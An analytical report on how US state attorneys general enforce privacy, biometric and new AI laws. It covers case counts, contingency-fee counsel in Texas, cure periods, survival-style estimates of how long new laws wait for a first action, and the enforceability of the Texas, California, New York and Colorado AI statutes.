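The seven companies with visible faults paid a median of $1.4 million, while Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion. An office that wants a steady run of cases should therefore look for broken opt-outs, but suing a very large company can bring in far more money.

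In four cases, an attorney general who used a new statute was following someone else's lawsuit. Meta and Google had already settled with private plaintiffs in Illinois over the same products when Texas sued them. Michigan sued Roku before Florida did, and Texas and Nebraska sued General Motors before California settled with it.

Following a private lawsuit takes a state less work than building a case from scratch. Bloomberg Law reports that enforcers "eagerly" use private cases because the plaintiffs' lawyers have already gathered evidence that the state would otherwise have to collect. The article draws on what enforcement staff said at meetings in 2025, so it is good evidence of how they describe their work but does not measure how often they reuse evidence.

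None of the sixteen cases concerns an employer's handling of its workers' data, although workers brought most of the federal suits under Illinois's biometric law. Arity, Allstate's data subsidiary, is the only defendant that few consumers would have knowingly dealt with. Companies that sell software to other businesses have so far faced little risk of action by these offices.

### Why children appear so often

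At least five of the sixteen cases include claims about children's or teenagers' data, which are easier to win. In California, a company may sell an adult's data until that person opts out, so the state has to show that the company hid the sale or ignored a request. If the company knows a user is under 16, it needs consent before selling the data, and a sale without consent is illegal even if nobody objected. The federal children's privacy law also lets attorneys general sue even if their state has no privacy statute.

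An attorney general who sues over harm to children can also expect support from both parties. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) reports that 44 attorneys general wrote to technology companies in August 2025 urging stronger protection for children on social media and chatbots. In December, 42 demanded that 13 companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings. By contrast, Democratic attorneys general had filed more than 60 suits against the Trump administration by mid-November, and Republican ones sometimes filed briefs on the other side. Signing a joint letter takes little effort, though, so the signature counts show agreement about the problem but don't help much in predicting who will sue.

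Laws written specifically for children face constitutional problems. At the start of 2026, a court had temporarily blocked Texas's App Store Accountability Act, and the state's SCOPE Act was struggling against legal challenges, according to Bloomberg Law. An office worried about losing such a case can use its general consumer protection law instead. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, lists Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox as companies that Paxton had sued or settled with under consumer protection law in the previous year, mainly over the safety of children. Harm to children is thus a good predictor of whether an office will act, but a much weaker one of whether it will use a new statute.

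### How many cases can a few lawyers bring?

Bloomberg Law reports that the California attorney general's privacy unit has about seven lawyers and that the enforcement division of CalPrivacy, the state's separate privacy agency, has more than twelve. From March 2025 through November 2026, the attorney general announced six CCPA settlements and the agency issued at least ten CCPA decisions on its own. Each office therefore produced about one public CCPA case for every two years of a lawyer's time.

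The match is partly luck, because the headcounts are rough, the agency was growing, and its lawyers also brought a series of quick cases against data brokers. The attorney general's lawyers also enforce other privacy laws and can borrow colleagues from the consumer protection section. Even so, the figures suggest that the number of lawyers limits the number of cases more than the type of office does. If so, a legislature that passes a new law without paying for more staff will mostly move lawyers from one kind of case to another.

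Many offices have never had lawyers who work only on privacy. Fishel and Shephard (2024), two lawyers at Troutman Pepper, blame tight state budgets, which led attorneys general to give the work to existing consumer protection or computer crime divisions. They list four states that had set up dedicated privacy units by October 2024: California, Texas, Virginia and New Hampshire.

Those specialist units make cases possible but do not guarantee them. California and Texas have together brought twelve of the sixteen cases, while no public case is known under Virginia's or New Hampshire's privacy law. New Hampshire's law only took effect in 2025, but Virginia's dates from 2023 and its unit from early 2024. Virginia and Texas must both let companies cure violations before suing, yet Texas sued Allstate within eight months of announcing its team.

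Small units also have a reason to sue under several laws at once. Bloomberg Law points out that doing so lets the privacy staff bring in lawyers from other teams and gives the state more chances to win on at least one claim. States may therefore use a new statute more often as an extra claim in a larger case than as the basis for a separate one. California's suits against Sling TV and Lyft, which combined the CCPA with the older Unfair Competition Law, fit this pattern.

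A new Texas database received 3,000 complaints in less than a year, far more than any attorney general's office has the lawyers to investigate. Such a database can help staff choose between companies, but it steers them toward problems consumers notice, such as an unanswered deletion request. It also lets companies call before an investigation begins and ask whether anyone has complained about them. Enforcers in all three states told companies they would treat such a call as a sign of good faith.

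### Cure periods filter the public cases

Connecticut and Oregon sent at least 60 cure notices and letters under their privacy laws, and one of them (less than 2%) led to a public penalty. Cure periods also change which companies end up in public cases. California and Connecticut pursued Sephora, DoorDash and TicketNetwork after deciding that the companies had not cured their violations. A company with equally serious violations that answered the letter and fixed its website would not appear in any count of enforcement actions.

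For this reason, the defendants under a law with a cure period are more likely to be companies that ignored or misled the office, or whose violations nobody could undo, and are not necessarily the worst offenders. Bloomberg Law advises companies that are unsure about their compliance to first consult a state with a right to cure, because enforcers there may be more open to questions. It warns that an offer to cooperate may come too late once an office has approved a case internally.

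Ending a cure period has not quickly produced more cases in Connecticut or Oregon. But investigations often take around two years, so it is too early to judge Oregon, where the mandatory period ended only in January 2026. Fishel and Shephard wrote in 2024 that about half of the cure periods in state privacy laws would expire a year after the laws took effect. Those expirations should make it easier to measure over the next few years whether ending a cure period leads to more cases.

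### States that share the work

States can make up for a shortage of lawyers by working together. Lawyers from the California, Texas and Virginia offices belong to groups of state privacy enforcers that speak every month. CalPrivacy is expanding the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, through which member states coordinate their priorities. Bloomberg Law expects small units to share research on companies that operate in several states, so that each office does not have to repeat the work.

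This can help a small office, as it did in Nebraska. Attorney General Mike Hilgers told Bloomberg Law (*States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*) that his consumer team has "six or seven lawyers" on any given day. Under his predecessor, Nebraska and Oregon led the 40-state coalition that settled with Google over location tracking in 2022, and Nebraska received $11.9 million.

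Cooperation probably makes enforcement narrower as well as cheaper. States are agreeing on a smaller set of priorities, partly to help companies decide which laws to deal with first. A company may face action from several states at once if its conduct falls under those priorities, or from none if it doesn't.

### Contingency counsel

A state can also hire a private law firm on contingency. The firm supplies the lawyers and takes a share of the recovery only if the state wins or settles, so the attorney general needs no budget for the case. This makes it possible for one state to sue a company such as Meta without other states.

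In Texas, the firm receives either a percentage of the recovery or four times its hourly billings, whichever is lower, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. In the Meta case, Keller Postman's 11% share would have been $154 million, but the hourly formula gave a lower figure, so the firm billed about $97 million including expenses. Zina Bash, the co-lead counsel, had been a senior lawyer in Paxton's office before joining the firm. The state owed $24,570 for one day of her work in May 2024, which included the mediation. At her old salary, the same hours would have cost the state $641.

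Keller Postman recorded some 28,000 hours and McKool Smith about half as many, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). ProPublica puts the total payment to the two firms at $143 million, and expenses probably explain the difference from the $136 million billed. The payment is about a tenth of the Meta settlement, well below the third that lawyers usually take in private class actions in Illinois. Norton Rose Fulbright's contracts could bring it more than $350 million from the Google settlement, or about a quarter, although it had not submitted its final bill when ProPublica published.

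These terms encourage firms to pursue very large claims. Keller Postman's fee works out at about $3,330 an hour, which implies an ordinary rate of about $830 before the multiplier. At that rate, its 28,000 hours were worth $23 million. An 11% share would reach that amount only in a settlement of about $210 million. The same share of California's record CCPA settlement, with General Motors, would have been $1.4 million. A smaller case takes fewer hours, but a firm that risks years of unpaid work will prefer a rich defendant, millions of affected people and a statute with a high penalty per violation. Cases under the Texas biometric law, which allows up to $25,000 per violation, suit this model well, while a case over a regional retailer's broken opt-out link does not.

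#### How Texas came to rely on private firms

Through 2019, Paxton's office signed only nine contracts with outside lawyers, all unpaid or at hourly rates. In 2020 it was preparing an antitrust suit against Google over online advertising, and staff expected to handle the case themselves, according to The Texas Tribune's *After whistleblowers left Texas attorney general's office* (2021). That autumn, seven senior advisers reported Paxton to the FBI over suspected bribery. His accusers, including Darren McCarty, who was due to lead the Google case, quit or lost their jobs. Paxton hired two private firms on December 16 and sued Google the same day. The federal investigation ended without charges.

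The loss of senior staff probably pushed the office toward private firms, but it does not explain why the office continued to use them. Paxton replaced the lawyers, and the divisions that handle such cases kept more than 80 employees. Since 2015 the office has approved 13 contingency contracts. By ProPublica's count, California and New York signed none over the same period and Pennsylvania signed one.

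Smaller states have more reason to hire outside firms, and some do. Bloomberg Law obtained contracts in which one firm working on state privacy cases typically takes 20%. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter dated April 29, the Iowa Attorney General's office asked for permission to hire a firm on contingency to investigate, and possibly sue, OpenAI. Osano's survey of privacy enforcement had found no cases or letters under Iowa's own privacy law. So an office with little public record on technology can prepare for a case against one of the largest AI companies without first building a specialist team.

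#### Objections and replies

Critics of the Texas contracts worry most about favoritism, because the attorney general can choose a firm without inviting bids. Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his impeachment trial, later won a contingency contract for an antitrust case. Norton Rose Fulbright and its lawyers have given $39,500 to Paxton's campaigns since he took office. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who studies attorneys general, told ProPublica he would like to know what justifies keeping these contracts off the open market. Buzbee replied that the contract requires covering large expenses with no guarantee of payment, and that it is a worse deal than his normal work.

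Another objection is that Texas does not need to hire private lawyers. Chris Toth, a former director of NAAG, said that large states should have in-house lawyers who can match anyone. The Texas office has more than 700 lawyers. Paxton told legislators that companies with "practically unlimited resources" would overwhelm most legal teams, and his office adds that contingency cases had brought in more than $2 billion. Comparing Texas's settlement with Google to California's $93 million location settlement cannot show how much the private lawyers added, because the Texas deal also covered biometric and browsing claims.

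McCarty's objection is that a firm that earns a share of the money has less reason to fight for changes in a company's conduct. The two Google settlements support this. The 40-state agreement required new disclosures, limits on sharing location data and annual compliance reports, while a Google spokesperson said the Texas agreement would bring no new restrictions. The Meta settlement is a partial exception, since it included a court order on biometric data. Two settlements are limited evidence, but the incentive is clear from the contracts.

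Texas had a worse case in 1998, when Attorney General Dan Morales used private firms to win a $17 billion settlement from tobacco companies and their fees came to $3.2 billion. Morales tried to steer $500 million of that to a friend who had done very little work on the case, and later went to prison on related charges. Texas then tied contingency fees to hours worked. A group that lobbied for the change told the Southeast Texas Record that it prevents "outrageous fees". Florida goes further. It requires competitive bidding for most contracts and a written explanation of why the state needs a contingency fee, and it caps the fee at $50 million, which would have cut Keller Postman's fee almost in half.

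### Ambition and party

Every Texas attorney general since 1999 has run for higher office. John Cornyn became a US senator, Greg Abbott became governor, and Paxton ran for the Senate in 2026 and lost. The biometric law was in force for at least part of each man's time as attorney general, but neither Cornyn nor Abbott sued under it. Ambition alone therefore cannot explain the 2022 suits.

Colorado offers a counterexample from the other party, which suggests that an attorney general can win higher office without enforcing a privacy law. Attorney General Phil Weiser, a Democrat, won the governorship in November 2026 (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*), though he had brought no clear public case under the state's privacy law in more than three years.

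Ambition probably matters more for the choice of target. In Route Fifty's *Big Tech finds a foe in Texas' robust consumer protection laws* (2026), a political strategist describes a growing hostility to "Big Tech oligarchs" that extends from Bernie Sanders to Ken Paxton. A suit against a company like Meta now appeals to voters in both parties, which was not true in 2001. Ambition is hard to distinguish from a desire to enforce the law, because publicity is also a tool of enforcement. In Citron's example, Kamala Harris used Twitter to get United Airlines to provide a privacy policy. Harris later won a Senate seat, but an attorney general with no further ambitions might have used Twitter the same way.

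An attorney general's party does not predict whether the office enforces these laws. Democrats brought ten of the sixteen cases and Republicans six, but California alone brought nine, and four of the six states that brought cases had Republican attorneys general. The Democratic offices had already settled all ten of their cases when they announced them, while the Republican offices began all six of theirs by suing with no settlement in place. This difference probably reflects California's approach more than party, since the Democratic attorneys general of New Mexico and Michigan sued Meta and Roku, respectively, under other laws.

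### Who takes office in January 2027?

California will change least because the official behind all nine CCPA settlements will stay. Rob Bonta easily won a second term, according to Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). In Colorado, Secretary of State Jena Griswold, a Democrat, will succeed Weiser, as KOAA News 5's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026) reported on election night. As governor, Weiser will sign or veto changes to the laws Griswold enforces.

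Texas will change most. Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator and corporate litigator, beat the Republican Mayes Middleton by more than five points. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* that Johnson is the first Democrat to win the office since 1994. In an interview in The Gilmer Mirror's *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he’ll scrutinize Paxton’s tenure* (2026), Johnson named consumer protection and antitrust enforcement among his most urgent priorities and said Paxton had neglected them. That criticism is odd given that the office won $2.775 billion from Meta and Google, although private firms did much of the work.

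Johnson also plans to review cases he considers political. Paxton's office has dropped almost two dozen contentious suits since the election, but those The Gilmer Mirror names are against nonprofits and out-of-state doctors, not technology companies. During the campaign Johnson proposed an "AI audit" of the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws, followed by requests for new legislation, according to Axios' *Texas AG candidate unveils "AI audit" plan* (2026). This suggests that Texas will keep pursuing technology companies, perhaps with more of its own staff.

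The private firms have more to lose. A firm on a contingency contract has to finance a case for years, and if a new attorney general drops it, there may be no recovery to share. A year before Johnson took over, Bloomberg Law's *Paxton’s Exit Leaves Texas Law Firms Wondering What Comes Next* (2025) reported that the next attorney general could affect what work firms get and whom they hire. It listed four contenders, all Republicans.

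## What waiting times and yearly rates does the record support?

Based on the dates of the privacy and biometric cases, the chance of a first public action is roughly 10% within one year of an attorney general being able to enforce a new statute, 27% within two years and 50% within four. The margins of error are wide. Later actions are harder to predict because California accounts for most of them.

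### Measuring the wait

The waiting time for each state statute runs from the first day the attorney general could enforce it to the first public action that pleads a violation of it. The 21 statutes in the sample are the 20 comprehensive privacy laws and CUBI, the Texas biometric law. Pooling the privacy laws makes sense because most of them are similar. Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* counts at least 15 states that adopted the "Virginia model", in which only the attorney general can sue.

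Attorneys general have brought public actions under seven of the 21.

| Statute | Enforceable from | First public action | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky privacy law | January 1, 2026 | By January 13, 2026 | Under 2 weeks |
| Texas privacy law (TDPSA) | July 1, 2024 | January 2025 | 6 months |
| Florida privacy law | July 1, 2024 | October 2025 | 15 months |
| Utah privacy law | December 31, 2023 | June 30, 2025 | 18 months |
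| Connecticut privacy law | July 1, 2023 | July 8, 2025 | 24 months |
| California privacy law (CCPA) | July 1, 2020 | August 24, 2022 | 26 months |
| Texas biometric law (CUBI) | September 1, 2001 | February 14, 2022 | 245 months |

Counting CUBI from April 2009 would give 154 months, but the law only got a new section number that month. The date for Kentucky comes from Captain Compliance's *Kentucky Attorney General Files First Enforcement Action* (2026), which reported the suit on January 13. Kentucky is also one of eleven states where companies still had the right to cure violations at the start of 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *2026 Privacy Compliance Uplifts and Enforcement Risks*. Twelve days leaves little time for a cure period, so a court might find the claim came too early. In the other states with mandatory cure periods, the attorney general could not sue until a month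 or two after the count begins, so the table slightly overstates the delay.

The waiting times depend more on which event is counted than on these details. If a first letter counted, Colorado would be among the fastest states, at eleven days, but it has gone 41 months without a clear public case. *Attorney General Jay Jones Opposes Federal Legislation*, from the Virginia Attorney General, describes a privacy unit that is "actively reviewing consumer complaints". Oregon's office has resolved dozens of complaints by letter. All three laws count as "unused" below, meaning only that no public action is known.

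### Why the average misleads

The seven waits average 48 months. Counting CUBI from 2009 lowers the average to 35 months, and leaving it out lowers it to 15. None of these figures is a good forecast for a new law, because they all exclude the 14 laws without a public action.

The problem is worst for recent laws. Smith Anderson's *Data Privacy in 2026* counts eight states whose privacy laws took effect in 2025 and three whose laws took effect on January 1, 2026. Kentucky's is the only one of these eleven laws with a known action, which came less than two weeks after the law took effect. An average of only the enforced laws would therefore lead a legislator to expect a suit within two weeks, although the other ten laws had produced no known case by May 2026.

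An unused law still provides information about waiting times. Virginia's wait, for example, is longer than 47 months, though nobody knows by how much. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The Kaplan-Meier method can include such cases, and medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age at which a law had its first action, the method takes all the laws that were unused and under observation just before that age and calculates the share that remained unused. It then multiplies these shares together.

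For 11 of the 14 unused laws, the evidence ends in May 2026 with Osano's *The State of US Privacy Enforcement, 2026* (2026), so the calculation counts their age only up to May 1. It counts the laws in Virginia, Colorado and Oregon until early December.

| Months since enforcement could begin | First action under | Laws observed and unused until then | Share still unused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
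| Under 1 | Kentucky privacy law | 21 | 95% |
| 6 | Texas privacy law | 17 | 90% |
| 15 | Florida privacy law | 14 | 83% |
| 18 | Utah privacy law | 8 | 73% |
| 24 | Connecticut privacy law | 6 | 61% |
| 26 | California privacy law | 5 | 49% |
| 245 | Texas biometric law | 1 | 0% |

The second row illustrates the calculation. After Kentucky's suit, 20 of 21 laws (95%) were unused. Maryland's, Indiana's and Rhode Island's laws were less than six months old when the survey ended, so the next step excludes them and starts with 17 laws. Texas then sued Allstate under its privacy law, which left 16 of the 17 unused, so the share unused falls to 95% × 16/17, or 90%.

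The chance of a first action is 100% minus the share of laws still unused. That gives 10% within one year, 27% within two and 51% within four. Extending the two-year window by one week raises its figure to 39%, because Connecticut announced its settlement one week after its law's second anniversary.

With so few laws, chance could produce very different results. The 95% confidence intervals run from 3% to 36% for one year, 10% to 60% for two, and 25% to 83% for four. Beyond four years, CUBI is the only law left in the calculation, so there is almost no evidence about what happens to a privacy law that is still unused at that age.

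### How far do the estimates move?

| Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10% | 27% | 51% |
| CUBI counted from 2009 instead of 2001 | 10% | 27% | 51% |
| CUBI left out | 11% | 30% | 58% |
| All 14 unused laws stayed unused until December 2026 | 10% | 22% | 44% |
| Three narrower, slow laws added | 9% | 22% | 39% |
| Colorado's 23andMe settlement counted as a first action | 10% | 27% | 68% |
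| Only the pace from January 2025 to May 2026 | 27% | 46% | 71% |

The disagreement over when CUBI began affects only the average, not these chances, because CUBI went unused for far more than four years from either date.

The three added laws are Washington's biometric law, California's law on connected devices and Connecticut's student privacy law, which went unused for about nine years. Adding them probably makes enforcement look too slow, since this report includes them partly because their enforcement has been slow. The first state case under the federal medical privacy law took only eleven months, and including it would shorten the estimated wait.

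There is little evidence at longer waits. If Colorado's 23andMe settlement formally rests on the state's privacy law, that one case raises the four-year estimate by 17 percentage points.

The last row of the table addresses a more basic problem. Enforcement has sped up, but the main estimate assumes that a law's age determines its chance of a first action, regardless of the year. Osano found more activity under comprehensive privacy laws between January 2025 and May 2026 than in the previous five years combined. Outside California, no attorney general brought a first action under such a law before 2025, and then five did so within about a year.

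From January 2025 to May 2026, privacy laws outside California that had not yet been used were enforceable for a combined 16 years, and five of them saw a first action. That is a rate of 0.31 first actions per law per year. If the rate stays constant, a law has a 27% chance of a first action within one year. If none of the remaining laws saw a first action between May and December 2026, the rate falls to 0.21, and the chances are 19% within one year, 34% within two and 56% within four. For a privacy law that takes effect now, these figures are probably a better guide than the main estimate, which includes waits from earlier years when hardly any office was using these laws.

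#### States do not act independently

All these calculations treat each state's decision as independent, but attorneys general coordinate. Eight sued OpenAI under older laws on the same day in October 2026, with the same core allegation, as Zweifel-Keegan describes. If eight states did the same under their own unused privacy statutes, a simple count would record eight first actions, but the states would have made something closer to one joint decision.

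The Consortium of Privacy Regulators includes the attorneys general of Colorado, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Oregon, according to Francis and colleagues. These seven states have half of the 14 unused laws, and a single joint case could easily end the wait for all seven on the same day. The confidence intervals therefore understate the true uncertainty.

### Actions per statute-year

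A first action shows that an office is willing to use a statute, but not how often it will. The enforcement rate is the number of actions divided by the number of statute-years. A law enforceable for two years counts as two statute-years, and so do two laws enforceable for one year each.

| | Before 2024 | January 2024 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy law | 1 action in 3.5 statute-years (0.29 a year) | 8 in 2.9 (2.7 a year) |
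| The 19 other comprehensive privacy laws | 0 in 2.0 | 5 in 36.8 (0.14 a year) |
| Texas biometric law | 2 in 22.3 (0.09 a year) | 0 in 2.9 |
| All 21 laws | 3 in 27.8 (0.11 a year) | 13 in 42.6 (0.30 a year) |

The later column assumes that the laws Osano last checked in May stayed unused until December. If any were used in that time, the true rate is somewhat higher.

The overall rate almost tripled, but California accounts for most of the change. Its rate rose almost tenfold, from one action in three and a half years to eight in less than three. The other 19 privacy laws have produced about one action for every seven statute-years since 2024. They produced none before then, but they had been enforceable for only two statute-years in total. At the later rate, we would expect about 0.3 actions in that time, so the lack of earlier actions is weak evidence that their rate has changed.

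Only California has followed its first action with a steady series of cases, bringing eight more in a little over four years. By May 2026, Connecticut, Utah, Florida and Kentucky had each brought only one known action, and the time since those actions totaled two and a half years across the four states. Texas is harder to judge because its attorney general may have brought less prominent suits under the state's privacy law.

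#### Why published counts differ

Published trackers can suggest much more enforcement. Troutman's data covers 307 enforcement activities through April 2026, while attorneys general had brought 14 well-documented actions under the 21 statutes by then. Both numbers can be right, because Troutman counts much more than suits under new statutes. But using its total to predict how often states will sue under a new statute would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 20.

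A narrower count can also mislead. Francis and colleagues count 15 actions for 2025, but an attorney general used a comprehensive privacy law in only seven of them. The other eight are Texas's five television suits and three decisions by California's privacy agency.

Lawyers' counts for California agree with the one used here. White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors*, for example, lists the settlement as the eighth enforcement action under the CCPA. That number is correct only for the attorney general, since the state's privacy agency had also issued several CCPA fines by then.

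### How much does an unused law prove?

A law with no enforcement actions has an observed rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. If actions happen at a constant rate and none has happened in T years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T, by the rule of three. At that rate, the exponential formula for waiting times gives a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of seeing no action in T years.

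Virginia's law had been enforceable for about 3.9 years by early December 2026 without a public case, so the upper bound is 3/3.9, or 0.77 actions a year. Virginia's rate could still be as high as one case every 16 months, but it is very unlikely to match California's recent rate of 2.7 a year.

A limit on the yearly rate for a typical privacy law has to take in the five first actions elsewhere as well as the 14 unused laws. The unused laws have about 20 documented statute-years without an action between them, so pooling them alone would give a much tighter limit of 3/20, or 0.15 a year. That would be like estimating how often a coin lands heads from only the tosses that came up tails, because these laws were selected for having had no actions.

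The rule also fails if the rate changes. At the start of February 2022, CUBI had gone unused for more than 20 years, so the rule gave an upper bound of about 0.15 suits a year. At that rate, the chance of two or more suits in the following year would have been about 1%. But Texas changed course, suing Meta that month and Google in October.

### How many violators face a public case?

The rate per statute-year measures how often an office acts, but a company deciding whether to comply needs to know its own risk of facing enforcement. Estimating that risk requires a count of violators, which is unavailable under most privacy laws because companies do not have to declare that the law covers them. California's Delete Act is an exception because it requires data brokers, which sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with, to register.

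The law requires brokers to publish, by July 1 each year, how many requests they receive under each of five privacy rights, such as requests to delete data or stop selling it. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025 and again 45 days after that year's deadline. Even at the second check, only 9% had published all five figures, and about 45% had published none.

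Next, the researchers tested how brokers let people make requests. They randomly chose 50 of the 238 brokers that published no figures. They ranked the other 284 by the number of requests received, split them into four equal groups, and randomly chose 50 from each. They then weighted the results to represent all 522 brokers.

| Apparent violation | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| At least one CCPA violation | 72% |
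| No way to use all six rights in the CCPA | 43% |
| Identity check where the law forbids one | 37% |
| Excessive information to search or scroll through | 30% |
| Broken links or contact details | 10% |
| No privacy policy | 3% |

If the 72% rate holds for all 522 brokers, about 376 of them have at least one apparent violation. None of the California attorney general's nine CCPA settlements is with a data broker. The state's privacy agency announced its first CCPA case against a data broker in August 2026. The Iowa company allegedly asked people for unnecessary information before letting them opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*.

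In roughly the year after the audit, there was one public case for 376 apparent violators, a rate of about 0.3%. That rate may be too high, because the Iowa company had allegedly failed to register and so may not have been among the 522. If none of the 376 has faced a case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/376, or about 0.8%.

The long-run risk could be several times higher. California's streaming cases took about two years, so investigations that began after the summer of 2025 may not be public yet. The researchers also judged the violations from outside, and a regulator with access to a broker's records might excuse some of them. On the other hand, companies that registered had already obeyed one part of the law, and brokers that never registered probably comply less with the rest.

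The figures are striking because these rules are not obscure. The privacy agency had already fined Honda and Todd Snyder, partly for demanding verification from people who wanted to opt out, and in March 2026 it fined Ford $375,703 for the same practice. By the audit's estimate, about 190 registered brokers were making such unlawful demands in 2025.

Enforcers who wait for complaints are unlikely to find the worst offenders. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided their sample in half by the number of requests brokers received. In the half with fewer requests, 55% of brokers did not let people use all their rights, compared with 18% in the other half. A broker that few people contact, or that makes itself hard to contact, will probably draw few complaints.

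The risk seems higher for brokers that do not register. Most of the agency's 17 data broker cases were about registration. In September, a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, as Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports. At the statutory rate of $200 a day, that covers 182 days. Nobody knows how many brokers fail to register, but if there were 300, the chance of a public case would be almost 6%. The law sets no fine for failing to publish request figures, which probably helps explain why so few brokers publish them all.

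Other audits find widespread noncompliance. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2020 Consumer Reports study, which found brokers' opt-out procedures so burdensome that they substantially impaired people's ability to use them. The auditors of New York City's hiring law found most of their potential violations at companies that the enforcing agency had already reviewed without objection, so the agency's lack of time to look was only part of the problem.

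The number of other companies violating the CCPA is unknown, but even if it were only 1,000, the attorney general's recent pace of 2.7 actions a year would give each a yearly risk of about 0.3%. Even at a 1% risk, the expected penalty would be $14,000 a year, based on the $1.4 million median for companies with visible faults. Investigations and forced product changes cost more than that, but the small expected penalty helps explain the warning from the privacy agency's enforcement head, quoted by White & Case, that fines "could become a cost of doing business if they're not higher".

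## Which AI laws depend on attorneys general, and will they last long enough to be enforced?

Texas, California, New York and Colorado have passed the best-known AI laws that leave enforcement to the attorney general. The Texas and California laws took effect in January 2026, and the other two are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado passed an earlier AI law in 2024, but the legislature repealed it before it took effect.

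The waiting times calculated from privacy laws are based on the assumption that an unused law stays available until an attorney general is ready to use it. An AI law can be repealed, blocked by a court or preempted (displaced by federal law) before then. Statisticians call this a competing outcome because it prevents the event they are studying from happening. The privacy sample can't be used to estimate this risk because it included only laws that were still in force.

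### Four laws and their terms

The table draws on the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act in a database of AI laws. Colorado's act uses the penalties in the state's general consumer protection law, and the penalty figure comes from ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

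| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Enforcer | Cure period | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) | January 1, 2026 | Do not build or use AI with certain harmful intentions | Attorney general; licensing agencies can add sanctions after the AG wins | 60 days | $12,000 per curable violation, $200,000 per uncurable one, $40,000 a day if it continues |
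| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Attorney general | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus a filing with a new state office | Attorney general; the office can fine companies over the filing | None | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Tell people when software influences major decisions about them; explain bad outcomes | Attorney general | 60 days if the AG thinks a cure is possible; ends in 2030 | $20,000 per violation |

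Colorado's act covers far more organizations than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply only to the few developers that train the most powerful models. It covers any employer, lender, landlord or school that lets software materially influence decisions such as whom to hire. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the act has no minimum company size and also applies to nonprofits.

The first duties under Connecticut's CART Act took effect on October 1, 2026. When employers give the notices that federal law requires before mass layoffs, they must now disclose whether AI played a part, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). An attorney general's office can easily check whether a notice addresses the question, but would need the employer's internal records to check whether the answer is true.

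Utah's 2024 law requires some businesses to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. The state's consumer protection division is the main enforcer, so the law is a weaker test of what attorneys general do.

### What Texas would have to prove

TRAIGA's main prohibitions for private companies depend on what the company intended:

- A company may not build or deploy AI in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, other self-harm, violence or crime.
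- It may not build or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group.
- It may not build or deploy AI with the sole intent of impairing people's constitutional rights.
- It may not build or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes.
- It may not intentionally build or distribute AI that simulates sexual conversations while imitating a child.

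Suppose an employer's software rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. Under TRAIGA, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, does not prove intent by itself. The state would also need something like an email or design document showing that the company wanted this result. Companies rarely record such an intention, and many would not have one.

The "sole intent" requirement is even harder to meet. People use general-purpose image generators for many harmless tasks, so a company can hardly have built one solely to produce illegal deepfakes. TRAIGA also protects a company if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. Together these provisions exclude most misuse of popular chatbots and image generators, so the law mainly covers products built for an illegal purpose.

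Two parts of the act may be easier to enforce. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment, normally by the day treatment starts, and failing to do so is a violation regardless of intent. Investigators could check for the disclosure by reading a clinic's forms. TRAIGA also makes any violation of CUBI, the Texas biometric law, a violation of its own section on biometric data. CUBI requires no proof of intent either. But the rest of TRAIGA's biometric section restricts only government bodies, so a private company could argue that this clause does too.

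#### From complaint to lawsuit

The act requires the attorney general to maintain an online complaint form. After a consumer complains through it, the office may issue an investigative demand for the system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards. For several of these items, a "high-level description" is enough, and such a description is unlikely to reveal an intention to discriminate. The office can also demand other documents it reasonably needs, which would probably be more useful in a case that requires proof of intent.

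The act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant's complaint may not be enough to start an investigation, even though hiring is an obvious place to look for discrimination.

If the attorney general's office finds a violation, it must notify the company in writing and wait 60 days. It cannot sue if, within that time, the company fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. A company could therefore run a deliberately discriminatory system until it receives notice, then fix it and pay no penalty. A court could decide that a violation causing irreversible harm, such as a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, cannot be cured, but the office would still have to wait the 60 days before suing.

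In court, the state must rebut a presumption that the company used reasonable care. The company also escapes liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing or through feedback from someone who believed a violation had occurred. Read literally, even the attorney general's notice might count as such feedback. Defendants have every reason to argue this, but a court would probably reject a reading that left so little to enforce.

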